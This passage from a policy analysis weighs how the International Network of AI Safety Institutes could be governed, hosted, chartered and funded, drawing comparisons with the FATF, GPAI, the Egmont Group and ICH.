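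A rotating chair would also need a proper handover. The G20, which is larger and also has no permanent secretariat, uses a "troika" in which the past, present and next presidencies work together. The Network could similarly name each coordinator a year ahead and have that country serve as deputy first. The deputy could then take over early if the coordinator withdrew or fell out with another member. Two-year terms would make handovers less frequent, but a full cycle through ten members would take 20 years. The members would probably have to limit the rotation to those willing to serve, and the rest would have to accept that they may never hold the chair.

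## What would change if the OECD or another international organisation hosted it?

The Future Society's third model would put the secretariat inside an organisation such as the UN or the OECD. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a Paris-based body of 38 mostly wealthy countries that compares their policies and writes standards for them. The secretariat's staff would no longer be civil servants of one Network member, which would remove the main objection to an office in London or Washington. Any other changes would depend on the terms the Network's members agreed with the host.

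### What a host supplies

The Network has no legal existence apart from its members, so it can't hire anyone, rent an office or open a bank account. A host organisation already has legal status and could do these things for it. The host would employ the staff, pay their salaries and pensions, arrange their visas, provide their offices, and collect the members' payments, including overdue ones. The members could still write their own rules on who may join the Network, who leads it and what the staff work on, which would leave the host with a largely administrative role.

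Organisations founded by treaty also have legal immunities, which would normally protect the secretariat's own staff, premises and files. *Safer together* counts immunity for the member institutes among the benefits of this model, but that goes too far. The British institute would remain a government body under British law wherever the secretariat was based. Immunity could still matter if the secretariat's files held unpublished test results, because a national court could not ordinarily order the secretariat to hand them over. Immunity would also make the secretariat harder to sue.

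The Future Society sees three other benefits. A well-known organisation could bring the Network credibility and contact with countries that have no institute. The OECD and the UN already have networks of AI experts. Their member countries are used to sharing costs by a formula, such as one based on national income.

The Future Society warns of slow procedures, less attention to the most advanced AI, and more difficulty working with companies, which might become less willing to share resources or give access to models. *Safer together* gives no examples to support these warnings. They can be tested against two bodies the OECD has hosted, one for more than 30 years and the other for four years before the OECD partly absorbed it.

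### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and its members check one another's compliance. The G7 founded it in 1989. No treaty established it, and its mandate creates no legal rights or obligations, so its legal basis is not much stronger than the Network's. But it has a permanent staff because the OECD supplies one.

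Under the FATF's *Financial Action Task Force Mandate* (2019), its secretariat is at the OECD's headquarters in Paris and its members' money passes through the OECD. The FATF's plenary, a meeting of all its members, makes the important decisions by consensus, including admitting members, approving the budget and work programme, and appointing the executive secretary, whom the president proposes. The staff take their instructions from the president, who owes a duty to the FATF alone. The OECD has no vote in the plenary and is listed as an observer, alongside Interpol and the World Bank.

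The FATF has 40 members, including 11 countries or territories outside the OECD, among them China, India, Brazil and Singapore. Another 11 countries belong to the OECD but not to the FATF. The OECD and the FATF discipline members separately. The OECD ended Russia's participation in its work in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, but the FATF suspended Russia's membership only in February 2023.

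The FATF's president changes regularly, but its secretariat stays in place. Presidents served for one year until 2019 and now serve a single two-year term. T. Raja Kumar, a senior official from Singapore, which is not an OECD member, was president from 2022 to 2024. His successor, Elisa de Anda Madrazo of Mexico, chaired her last plenary in June 2026, according to FATF. Vincent Schmoll worked in the secretariat from 1998 until his death in 2024 and advised 24 presidents. An office that members took turns to staff could not offer that kind of institutional memory.

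In June 2024 FATF's secretariat had 68 staff of 26 nationalities, including eight on loan from governments (FATF 2025). Its budget for the 2024 financial year was about 14.3 million. The accounts do not state a currency, but AML Intelligence's *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year* gives an earlier total in euros. Salaries and related payments made up 73 per cent of the budget, the OECD's overhead charge of 944,000 a little under 7 per cent, and running costs, including office rent, about 5 per cent.

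At the FATF's average cost per head, a three-person secretariat for the Network would cost roughly €630,000 a year, including about €42,000 for the host. The FATF's staff travel a great deal to support inspections, so a records office would probably cost less per person. But a very small office might pay a higher rate of overhead, because a host has to set up accounts and contracts for three people much as it does for 60.

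A host can collect money from members but can't make them give generously. Voluntary payments for particular projects supplied 34 per cent of the FATF's budget, and in April 2024 its ministers agreed to raise core funding so that the secretariat could plan and hire with more certainty.

### Thirty years of temporary mandates

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) was officially temporary for its first three decades. *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (Oxford International Organizations, 2015), a legal commentary, lists five fixed terms: 1989 to 1994, 1994 to 1999, 1999 to 2004, 2004 to 2012 and 2012 to 2020. *FATF Under Review* (BFSB, 2004), a notice from a Bahamian financial industry group, reports that the FATF announced in 2004 that it would continue only if its member governments agreed it was necessary. Its 33 members then renewed it for eight years, which FATF (2004)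 called a record.

Although nominally temporary, the Financial Action Task Force worked like a permanent body. It met in plenary three times a year and kept its office in Paris. Its remit also expanded from money laundering to include the financing of terrorism and later of weapons of mass destruction.

In 2017 the plenary decided to explore turning the FATF into a formal international organisation (Tilahun, *The Re-organization of the FATF as an International Legal Person*). In 2019, on the FATF's 30th anniversary, ministers instead made its mandate open-ended, on the grounds that the threats it addresses were lasting (FATF 2019). The FATF therefore became permanent without a treaty and without leaving its host.

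The Network could copy this sequence. A reluctant government would find a first mandate of three or five years easier to accept than a permanent commitment, and each renewal would give members a chance to close the office. But the FATF's early staff had the advantage of serving a body whose members had already agreed on a common task and started inspecting one another.

The FATF's separation from its host did not make it independent of its strongest members. Rodriguez Toribio (2022) studied FATF documents and interviewed 21 officials and other insiders for *Shades of (in)formality*. She found that powerful countries had agreed to more formal rules on technical matters, such as the scope of the standards and how members monitor compliance. They had kept the rules looser for the secretariat, admission and decision-making, where formality would have reduced their control more. This suggests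 the United States might accept an OECD-hosted office for the Network fairly easily, because hosting would not by itself reduce American influence.

Being based at the OECD also has a drawback. *Anti-Money Laundering and its Challenges*, from the British security think tank RUSI, includes leaving the OECD's headquarters among possible ways to make the FATF more representative of the world. The FATF is evidently still seen as a rich countries' club, even though the OECD has no vote in it.

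### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is closer to the Network in subject, but its history is less reassuring. Canada and France promoted it as a way to bring governments and experts together on the responsible use of AI. It launched in June 2020 with 15 members, including the European Union, India and Singapore.

The founders of the Global Partnership on AI split its work between Paris and Montreal. A small secretariat at the OECD in Paris served the council of ministers and the steering committee. Two expert centres supported the research, one created for the purpose in Montreal and one in Paris at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. Japan added a third in Tokyo in 2024. Experts from universities, companies and civil society sat in four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and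 innovation and commercialisation.

GPAI had its own council and members and a rotating lead chair, so on paper it was about as separate from the OECD as the FATF was. Two differences between GPAI and the FATF mattered more than the formal rules.

Funding was one problem for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Its experts were volunteers, and the governments that hosted its expert centres paid for most of the support they received. Canada and Quebec promised up to C$15 million over five years for the Montreal centre. GPAI grew to 29 members, but most of the newcomers brought no comparable funds, so its ability to carry out projects depended largely on two governments.

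GPAI's work also overlapped with the OECD's. The OECD had adopted its own principles on AI in 2019, which countries had to support to join GPAI, and it had an online observatory of AI policy and its own network of experts. Many governments belonged to both bodies, so their officials attended two sets of meetings on similar subjects. The OECD had no comparable programme on money laundering that could have absorbed the FATF's work.

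In July 2024, GPAI and the OECD announced in New Delhi an "integrated partnership" that would combine their AI work under GPAI's name. It included all 38 OECD countries, the EU, and the six GPAI countries outside the OECD (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore).

GPAI kept its name and its expert centres, and its six members from outside the OECD kept equal standing in the partnership, which is more than they would have had as guests on an ordinary OECD committee. But GPAI lost its separate membership, since countries that had never applied now belonged through the OECD. It also lost much of its separate programme, because its experts and the OECD's merged into one community supported by OECD staff. Its members could no longer easily move the partnership elsewhere.

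The merger was not necessarily a failure, since it reduced duplication, gave the work a steadier base than volunteers and two generous governments could provide, and had the members' agreement. A hosting agreement can protect the Network from its host, but it can't stop members from merging the two if they would rather pay for one organisation.

### Would all ten members fit?

Seven of the Network's members belong to the OECD, but Singapore and Kenya do not. The European Commission takes part in the OECD's work under a protocol to its founding treaty, but has no vote and pays nothing towards the regular budget.

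| Network member | In the OECD | In the FATF | In GPAI after the 2024 merger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The seven OECD countries | Full members | Full members | Members |
| European Union | Takes part without a vote | Full member, through the Commission | Member |
| Singapore | Not a member | Full member | Member |
| Kenya | Not a member | Only through a regional body | Not a member in July 2024 |

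If the Network became an ordinary OECD committee, three of its ten members would have a lower status than the rest. An arrangement like the FATF's would avoid this, because the Network's own rules would determine membership. The European Commission, which the Mission Statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes lists among the founding participants, is a full, fee-paying member of the FATF. Singapore has led the FATF, so it could presumably also coordinate an OECD-hosted Network.

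Kenya has a weaker place in the FATF, through its membership of the Eastern and Southern Africa Anti-Money Laundering Group, a regional body that is an associate member of the FATF and can attend its meetings. The FATF's plenary chooses its members, so the OECD's rules did not cause this. The Network has already admitted Kenya and could list it as a full member from the first day. Still, Kenya would be the only one of the Network's ten members with no seat in any of the three bodies in the table, and its officials would know the host organisation less well than their colleagues did.

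The OECD normally hires only citizens of its member countries, which would exclude Kenyans and Singaporeans from a Network secretariat it hosted. The FATF, whose secretariat is at the OECD, opens its vacancies to candidates from all FATF member countries, and the Network would need the same exception.

The OECD would also have to agree to host the Network. Its council, on which all 38 member countries sit, would probably have to approve this, and it normally decides by consensus. Thirty-one of those countries are not members of the Network in their own right, though many are represented in it through the EU. Some might ask why the OECD should host a group they could not join.

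### Speed, focus and companies

The FATF's record is evidence against the warning that a host would slow the Network down, at least if the host doesn't interfere in its decisions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FATF adopted special recommendations on terrorist financing by the end of October. Rodriguez Toribio attributes the FATF's quick agreements in crises partly to its informality. OECD procedures would govern the Network's contracts, purchases and hiring, so appointing the first two or three people might take months. Those procedures would slow a testing guide only if an OECD committee had to approve it, and the Network's members could rule out that requirement.

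Loss of focus is a more serious risk, and GPAI shows how it could happen. *Safer together* lists tasks on which the Network and the OECD could cooperate, such as monitoring AI incidents, assessing AI risk annually, and checking how companies apply the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. All are reasonable, and the OECD already works on some of them. A small secretariat at the OECD would find these tasks easier to take up than a technical dispute about how to grade an agent's behaviour in Telugu. Within a few years, its staff might spend most of their time on policy reports while the institutes did the testing without much help.

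In one respect, the Network is better protected from being absorbed than GPAI was, because the OECD has no laboratory that tests AI models and so could not fold the institutes' main work into its own. Members could strengthen that protection by approving a short work programme at a general meeting every year and by lending technical staff to the secretariat. Eight of the FATF's 68 staff were on loan in this way.

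The warning about companies applies mainly to a secretariat that tests models itself. Developers give unreleased models to national institutes, and they could continue to do so whichever organisation arranged the Network's meetings. Companies can also advise a body hosted by the OECD. The FATF, whose secretariat is based there, holds an annual forum with the private sector, and the crowdfunding company GoFundMe contributed to its October 2023 report on how terrorists raise money online.

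Adan and colleagues suggested that the Network might one day exchange technical details through secure channels, and cited the FATF as a body that helps financial intelligence units do this. But the secure system those units use belongs to the Egmont Group, a separate organisation with its own secretariat in Canada. Governments have kept the exchange of sensitive case files apart from the FATF's policy office in Paris. The Network could likewise have its host keep guides and translations while the institutes exchange secret information directly.

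The IAPS paper treats hosting by the OECD or the UN as something to explore once the Network is more consolidated. It does not discuss the risk that, while one member provides the coordinator, each change of government or quarrel between members can interrupt the work, as the previous two years have shown. A limited arrangement with the OECD, covering two or three staff for a fixed term, would not require much more consolidation. A specialised host outside the OECD is also conceivable. The Bank for International Settlements houses the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, but AI has no obvious equivalent.

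### A United Nations host

The UN would best solve the problem of membership. Kenya and Singapore are both members, and one of the UN's main offices is in Nairobi, so the secretariat could sit in Kenya. The European Union is an observer with extended rights to speak, but it cannot vote. A UN host would not have to open the Network to all 193 member states. UNOPS, a UN agency that provides administrative services, houses partnerships that have their own boards, such as the Cities Alliance, which works on urban poverty. But governments outside the Network would have a stronger claim to join a body that carried the UN's name.

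UN bodies on AI have formed more slowly than the Network. Governments called for a UN scientific panel on AI in September 2024. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and approved its members in February 2026, five months before its first assessment. The Network launched six months after the Seoul statement, and its members ran their first joint test that same month. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the UN, because ten willing governments can agree on a loose statement much faster than 193 can reach any agreement.

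The American position would probably rule out a UN host for now. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. The United States was also one of two countries that voted against the list of members for the scientific panel. A secretariat that keeps records and arranges calls would not control AI, but the administration is unlikely to make that distinction, given its opposition to the panel.

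Washington's attitude to the OECD looks milder. In 2020 Kratsios announced that the United States would join GPAI, which the first Trump administration had initially resisted, and he presented membership as a way to counter China. In January 2026 the second Trump administration ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, about half of them in the UN system, but not from the OECD. If the OECD hosted the office and members kept control of admission, Washington would have less to object to, chiefly because China could not enter the Network through its host.

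The Future Society advised the Network to choose UN projects selectively and to protect its independence and technical specialisation. It also advised the UN not to give the institutes so much weight that countries without one would lose their say. The Network could supply evidence to the UN's scientific panel on those terms without moving its secretariat into the UN.

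## What would a founding charter have to settle?

A founding charter would need rules on admission, decisions, the chair, the secretariat, confidential information, relations with companies, amendment and exit. The Network's members have only the 2024 Mission Statement, which sets out a purpose and four areas of work. The FATF, by contrast, can sit inside the OECD and still run its own affairs because its members have written down who decides what. The Network's members would also have to choose the charter's legal form, which determines who signs it and what happens to a member that ignores the rules.

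### Two networks that adopted their rules late

The Egmont Group consists of financial intelligence units, the national agencies that receive and analyse reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other businesses. The agencies first met in June 1995 and set up the group as an informal forum, according to the preamble of its current charter (Egmont Group, 2025). Twelve years later, in 2007, they adopted their first charter and opened a permanent secretariat in Canada.

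Other countries had also offered to host the secretariat, an official told the Canadian Parliament (openparliament.ca, 2007). Members developed the charter, secretariat and dues formula as parts of one reform, according to further testimony on openparliament.ca. Business Recorder reported that four to six staff would serve about 100 agencies. The group had 181 members by July 2025, according to EAG (2025), a Eurasian anti-money-laundering body.

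The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes common technical guidelines on medicines so that companies do not have to repeat the same studies for each country. Drug regulators and industry associations from the European Union, Japan and the United States founded it in 1990. They turned it into a non-profit association under Swiss law on 23 October 2015, according to its anniversary history (ICH, 2021). Brennan (2015), in *ICH Makes Organizational Changes*, reported that the council expected the change to help it take in more regulators and branches of industry. IFPMA (2015), the international association of drug manufacturers, also expected a "more stable operating structure". The council had 25 members and 41 observers after its November 2025 meeting (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, 2025).

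The Network is only two years old, so it is not late compared with the two older bodies, whose members worked at the same task for more than a decade before they adopted formal rules. But the Network's members have already changed its name and narrowed its focus.

### Who would sign?

The Mission Statement is a political declaration. Its main verbs are "plan", "intend" and "hope", and a member that ignored it would break no law. For a charter, the members could write a longer declaration of the same kind or choose a more binding instrument.

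| Legal form | Who would sign | What it binds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political declaration | Leaders, ministers or heads of institutes | Nobody in law | The Mission Statement |
| Memorandum between agencies | Ministers or heads of institutes | Usually nobody in law, but it can fix detailed procedures | US–UK memorandum on AI safety, April 2024 |
| Association under national law | Institutes, as founding members | The members, under the association's statutes and the law of its home country | ICH |
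| Treaty | Governments | States, under international law | The charter of the g7+ |

A memorandum suits practical matters such as staff exchanges and document handling. CSIS cites the memorandum between the United States and Britain as a forerunner of the Network. Ministers signed it, although it concerned work between the two countries' AI safety institutes.

An association would go further, because it could hire staff and open a bank account without a host organisation. CAGI, a Geneva centre that helps international bodies settle there, publishes model statutes for an association under Article 60 onwards of the Swiss Civil Code. Government agencies can belong to one. When ICH became an association, its members already included regulators from the United States, the EU, Japan and Canada, all of which also belong to the Network. An AI institute would still need permission under its own country's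 law to join and pay dues.

A treaty would give the Network the firmest basis, but it is the least likely choice. It would not require great powers or a large organisation. The g7+, a group of countries affected by conflict, registered its charter with the UN's treaty office in 2021. But governments would have to agree to it, and in the United States a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The European Commission could not bind the EU alone. In 1994 the European Court of Justice annulled the Commission's conclusion of a competition agreement with the United States because that power belonged to the Council, where the member governments sit.

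The heads of the Egmont Group's member agencies approved its charter, which states in its opening lines that it is binding. An agency that seriously breaks the rules faces a compliance process that can end in suspension or expulsion. Expulsion matters because the agency would lose access to the group's secure online system for exchanging financial intelligence, which it uses in investigations. The Network has no comparable service to withhold. It publishes its guidance for everyone, so an expelled institute would lose its seat at meetings and its part in drafting but could still read the guidance.

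The Egmont Group got its legal standing in Canada from a government regulation, not from its member agencies' charter. The Government of Canada's *Egmont Group of Financial Intelligence Units Privileges and Immunities Order* (2007) grants the group the legal capacities of a company and immunities modelled on the UN's. A host can reconsider such a grant. Global Affairs Canada's *Review of Egmont Group of Financial Intelligence Units Privileges and Immunities Order* examines whether the group still needs these powers and what repealing the order would do.

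Institutes rather than governments would probably sign any charter the Network could adopt soon. That would leave the charter vulnerable, because a minister can rename, merge or close an institute. Members of the Egmont Group must tell its secretariat about significant changes to their structure, mandate or operations, so that other members can check whether they still qualify. The Network could add an annex in which each government names the body that represents it, and let governments change that entry by letter. A change like the 2025 renaming of the American institute would then raise no doubt about who held the seat.

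### Purpose

The Mission Statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes lists research, testing, guidance and inclusion as priorities "as a first step", and the members have not published a second. The network's new name and description concern measurement, so a charter would have to settle whether its work still includes helping countries without institutes.

CSIS wanted the Network to state clearly its goals, research agenda and methods of cooperation, and perhaps to list the risks that members would test for. Adan and colleagues recommended work on common standards, above all for safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. They would have left out the question of how much risk is acceptable, because it depends more on values than on evidence. A charter could usefully leave it out too,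 since governments that disagree about regulating AI can still agree on how to measure what a model does.

*Safer together* raises a more ambitious possibility, mutual recognition, in which the institutes would accept one another's test results so that developers would not have to repeat the same test. Members would have to trust one another's work and have some way to inspect it. In the third joint testing exercise, graders from different institutes disagreed about whether the same behaviour was harmful. Members could publish shared methods without resolving such disagreements, but they would have to resolve them before recognising one another's verdicts. The purpose clause should therefore state whether recognition is an aim, since it would change the kind of staff and powers the Network needs.

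### Admission in three tiers

The Mission Statement contains no admission rule. Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers, with rights and duties for each.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core | Countries with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent national body | Vote, lead working groups, use all shared resources | Take part in all activities and help run the Network |
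| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is still new | Join working groups, use some resources, follow decisions without a vote | Contribute to working groups and share information |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | Join particular groups or projects, use selected resources | Give expert advice |

If the members applied the test for core membership strictly, they might have to demote some existing members. Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, CSIS reported that Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would set up institutes. Kenya would have been the harder case. As an associate, it would have lost its vote in a Network that lists inclusion among its aims. The charter could name all ten existing members as core members and apply the test only to newcomers, but Brazil might then object to having to pass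 a test that some founders never took.

France has its own seat alongside the EU's, so Germany could ask for one now that it has an institute, and other EU countries could follow. The Future Society regards the EU's membership as a model for groups of countries that want to share an institute. Sharing one would save money, but the charter would have to specify whether a country can have both its own vote and a share in a regional one.

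The Egmont Group's admission rules are more exact. An applicant must meet a definition of a financial intelligence unit, be fully operational, and be willing and legally able to exchange information with all the other units. In 2025 the members added 18 conditions on independence. For example, the appointment of an agency's head should be free of politics, and a parent ministry should not impose staff. The Network could copy the earlier conditions more easily than those on independence, because the American and British institutes both sit inside government departments and several others have similar parent bodies.

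A tiered charter would also need a way for members to move between tiers, which Adan and colleagues do not describe. The *Terms of Reference and Rules of Procedure* (2026) of ICMRA, the medicines regulators' coalition, include one procedure for becoming an associate and another for associates that want full membership. Without a published procedure, a country that built a strong institute would still depend on the core members' goodwill to gain a vote.

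### China and the consensus rule

China is the hardest case for any admission rule. In 2024, when China had no official national institute, Adan and colleagues suggested admitting its government as an associate, much as the British hosts of the Bletchley summit had invited Chinese officials to some meetings but not others. Alternatively, the Network could admit Chinese institutions or individual researchers as observers. They named candidates including a governance institute at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, which had built a widely used platform for evaluating models. The Atlantic Council similarly argued that the Network's narrow technical mandate might allow Chinese experts to take part even if some members did not want China in policy discussions.

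China has since set up a national institute. It would now be harder for the Network to choose a university laboratory over that institute, and the Chinese government might not let the laboratory accept. Associate membership is the more realistic option. Chinese officials can already read the Network's published guidance, so associate status would mainly let them help draft it. The other members would get criticism from people who test Chinese models. The danger is in working groups that circulate unpublished tests, because a developer could use the tests to train a model to pass them.

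China's entry, even as an associate, would depend on how the Network makes decisions, and the Network has never published a rule for this. In 2024, CSIS described the default as consensus or opting in. Willing members can opt in to a testing exercise and run it without the rest, but admission cannot work that way, because a country cannot belong to the Network for some members and not for others.

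If consensus lets any member block a decision, one objection from the United States would keep China out. Adan and colleagues noted the American concern that China might misuse AI. Any member could also block Brazil or Germany for reasons unrelated to the quality of their institutes. Members would be cautious about every admission, because a new core member, such as China, could block later applicants and changes to the charter.

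The Egmont Group uses a weaker kind of consensus, which it defines as general agreement after due consideration of any formal and substantiated objection. The chair decides whether an objection is substantiated and must ensure that no single member can block a decision once, in the chair's opinion, the group has addressed that member's objection.

Membership tiers would make this rule easier to use. If a member objected that Chinese officials might see sensitive material, the chair could propose associate status for China, without access to that material, and then rule that the group had addressed the objection. But the rule relies on a chair willing to overrule a powerful member. A British chair would have found that very difficult in September 2026, when Washington was restricting Britain's access to new American models.

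Voting would be clearer, but Adan and colleagues gave core members "full voting rights" without specifying a majority. If admission needed seven of the ten votes, any four members could block it. The four members in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia) could therefore keep China out by voting together, but the United States could not do so alone. If it were outvoted, it might stop taking part, and the Network would then lose more than it gained by admitting China. Under the weighted influence that CSIS favoured, the United States might not be outvoted.

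Drug regulators combine the two methods. ICH's Assembly tries to reach consensus and votes only if that fails, according to slides from PAHO, the health agency for the Americas. This changes the bargaining because a lone objector knows that the others can proceed. The Network could reasonably require consensus to admit core members and seven votes to admit associates and observers. Members could then bring new countries into the technical work without giving those countries a veto.

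### The chair and the secretariat

A charter needs to settle whether the chair is a country or a person. The Network has treated the post as belonging to a country, but it still fell vacant in 2025. In the Egmont Group, the chair is a person from a member agency who serves a two-year term, which the members can extend by two more years. A vice-chair takes over if the chair leaves the agency, falls ill or cannot finish the term. A similar clause would have given the Network an acting chair in early 2025 without a meeting.

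None of the proposals written for the San Francisco meeting defines a chair's duties. Under the Egmont charter, the chair represents the group, presides at its meetings, builds consensus and oversees the head of the secretariat, while the heads of the agencies keep every power they have not explicitly delegated. A similar clause reserving undelegated powers would suit the Network, whose members have never publicly agreed on what a coordinator may do on their behalf.

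The Egmont charter limits the secretariat in a similar way. The heads approve its structure, mandate and annual plan, and endorse the choice of an executive secretary, who then hires the other staff. If the chair takes action against the executive secretary, the heads can hear an appeal. This protects the staff from a chair who wants them to serve one country's interests. That protection would matter more in the Network, because a large member can more easily dominate a group of ten than a group of 181.

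### Confidential information

The Mission Statement lets each institute decide whether to share results from its own evaluations. Adan and colleagues considered it safe for institutes to share lessons about how they set themselves up, software for running tests, opinions on which models to test and definitions of an AI incident. They considered it unsafe to share details of a model's design, or of techniques that draw out its hidden abilities, because these could help someone build a more powerful system.

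Adan and colleagues saw benefits in giving the whole Network access to unreleased models. More institutes could test the models before release, companies could deal with one body instead of several, and governments could ask for the same documents and safety tests. They advised against it anyway, partly because some members have weak cybersecurity. Technical details might also allow others to copy dangerous capabilities, and some test results, such as those on cyberattacks, concern national security. Companies might share less with any one institute if they knew that others would see the results, and they might be especially reluctant to share information that would reach the EU AI Office, which is a regulator. The American and British institutes, which had the closest relations with developers, might not want to extend their arrangements to the whole Network.

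A charter rule borrowed from the Egmont Group, a network of financial intelligence units, would solve only part of this problem. Egmont members must keep another unit's information confidential, and they need that unit's prior consent to pass it on or use it for a new purpose. In an emergency, the chair can suspend an agency's access to the secure system, but the other heads must confirm the suspension. Financial intelligence units receive their information by law, whereas most AI institutes get theirs through voluntary agreements with companies, so the company would have to consent as well as the institute. CSIS warned in 2024 that institutes might also face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models.

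Some members are now arranging such exchanges outside the Network. Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). They will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", hold regular exchanges on new capabilities and risks, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The statement does not mention the Network. Every Five Eyes country except New Zealand belongs to the Network, so six of the Network's ten members are outside these channels.

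The agreement fits the advice of Adan and colleagues, who thought institutes with existing intelligence relationships might be best placed to share methods for testing national security risks. The agreement also creates an inner group that no charter recognises. The Network could accept this and ask only that the group warn other members when a secret finding shows that a shared test or published guide is wrong, which it could often do without revealing the finding. The warning would matter most to Kenya, Singapore and the other members that have no access to the channels.

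### Companies in the room

The Mission Statement refers to "partners" and "stakeholders" but does not define a role for companies. The Future Society wanted the Network to use companies' knowledge and access to models while guarding against industry capture, and to include civil society. Adan and colleagues proposed admitting companies only as observers. Companies could join working groups on topics such as test methods or model documentation, but probably not a group that set the Network's priorities. The Network could invite them to only some meetings or take their views mainly through formal consultations. It could also require them to keep the voluntary safety commitments they made at the White House and in Seoul.

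That last condition would need a procedure for judging whether a company had kept its word. The company might dispute the judgement or stop cooperating with the institute that made it. A secretariat could collect the evidence, but the members would have to decide.

The two older bodies treat industry in opposite ways. The Egmont Group admits only governmental or intergovernmental bodies as observers, treats private firms as occasional guests and, according to the Egmont Group website, accepts no money from them. Three of ICH's six founding members were industry associations, and all three sat on its Management Committee, according to the Graduate Institute (2019). But when the ICH Assembly holds a vote, only regulators take part, and they have the final say on guidelines.

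ICH's model would be riskier for the Network than for drug regulators. A drug company needs the regulator's approval to sell a medicine, which gives regulators a strong position even when industry helps write the rules. Most AI institutes need the companies more than the companies need them. Observer status for companies is therefore safer, and the charter could define it precisely. As an observer at ICH, IFPMA may send two nonvoting delegates to meetings and appoint one expert and one alternate to each working group (IFPMA, 2024). ICH also admits trade associations instead of individual firms, so it does not have to choose among competitors. The Network could do the same, although the few frontier companies know things about their models that an association would not.

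### Amendment and exit

The Mission Statement has no amendment clause, and the members changed the Network's name in 2025 without publishing a revised text. Other bodies revise their rules routinely. ICMRA, the medicines regulators' coalition, approved version 16 of its terms of reference in April 2026 by written procedure, without waiting for a meeting. The Egmont Group needs consensus to amend its charter. When it tightened its membership conditions in November 2025, it gave existing members three years to comply.

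The Network's members could make the purpose, the voting rule and the admission test hard to change, and put the rest in annexes they could update by email. If they required consensus for every amendment, any member that benefited from a flaw in the voting rule could block its correction.

At present a member can leave the Network by no longer attending. The Egmont charter has rules for suspending and expelling agencies but none on resignation. Other legal forms would supply a default rule on leaving. Swiss law gives every member of an association the right to resign with notice, normally six months before the end of a calendar year. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty without an exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

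A government that distrusts international bodies will find it easier to sign if the charter explains how to leave. Six months' notice would give the other members time to replace a departing coordinator and take over its projects. A departing institute should also return or destroy confidential material and remain bound to secrecy after it leaves. An institute that closes would find this hard because its staff may have moved to other jobs, so its government would need to accept these duties when the institute signs.

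## Who would pay for a secretariat, and would paying buy influence?

Each government still pays for its own part in the Network's work, so Britain, as coordinator, covers the cost of coordination. Britain's published spending plans give a single figure for its institute, with no separate amount for the Network.

### Three sources of money

Adan and colleagues thought a secretariat could start on voluntary contributions, perhaps from the institutes or other parts of their governments. A few willing members could then open an office without first agreeing what everyone owed. If the Network became more of an institution, members could move to assessed contributions, which are required payments calculated by a formula, for example one based on GDP. Without a host, the members could write the formula into the statutes of their own association.

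The third source is companies, philanthropic foundations and civil society organisations. Adan and colleagues thought this money would best suit specific projects, and only with stronger transparency rules, which they did not specify. The Network could publish every gift and refuse outside money for core staff salaries. Company money is the most awkward kind, because the institutes test the companies' products. To avoid a conflict of interest, the tech investor Ian Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the British institute, which he co-founded and now chairs, according to a New York Times article republished by the Indian Express. Companies can also help the institutes indirectly, as OpenAI has by urging American policymakers to give the US centre more money.

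Adan and colleagues wanted joint funding that could support working groups as well as an office, and help members who could not otherwise afford to take part. Equal payments would suit that last purpose badly, since the poorest members would pay as much as the richest.

### What the institutes have to spend

In 2024 CSIS estimated most institutes' budgets at around $10 million a year and the British institute's at about £50 million ($65 million). The Biden administration had asked Congress for an extra $47.7 million for the American institute and related work on AI research, standards and testing.

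The American institute received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Federal Budget IQ quotes congressional text that provides "up to" $10 million. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave the same figure and put it at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By then the American institute had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

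The British institute's budget is £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, according to DSIT (2025), the British science ministry. At the exchange rate in The Indian Express's article, £60 million is about $80 million. Inflation will reduce the value of that sum, and DSIT may move money between programmes, so it describes its figures as a guide. Still, the British institute now has roughly eight times the American centre's budget, up from six and a half times in 2024.

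The other members' budgets are harder to compare. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief by the European think tank CFG, puts Canada's budget at C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. It reports €46.5 million in initial funding for the EU AI Office, which also enforces the EU's AI law. Singapore's institute grew out of a centre that received a one-off grant of S$50 million in 2022. CFG could not establish the French or Japanese figures.

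To base dues on institute budgets, members would first have to agree on which spending to count. Otherwise, a government could lower its dues by moving some of its testing to another agency.

### Splitting a $3 million bill

Suppose, for illustration, that the secretariat cost $3 million a year. At the FATF's average cost per head, that would pay for about a dozen staff, whereas two or three could keep the records.

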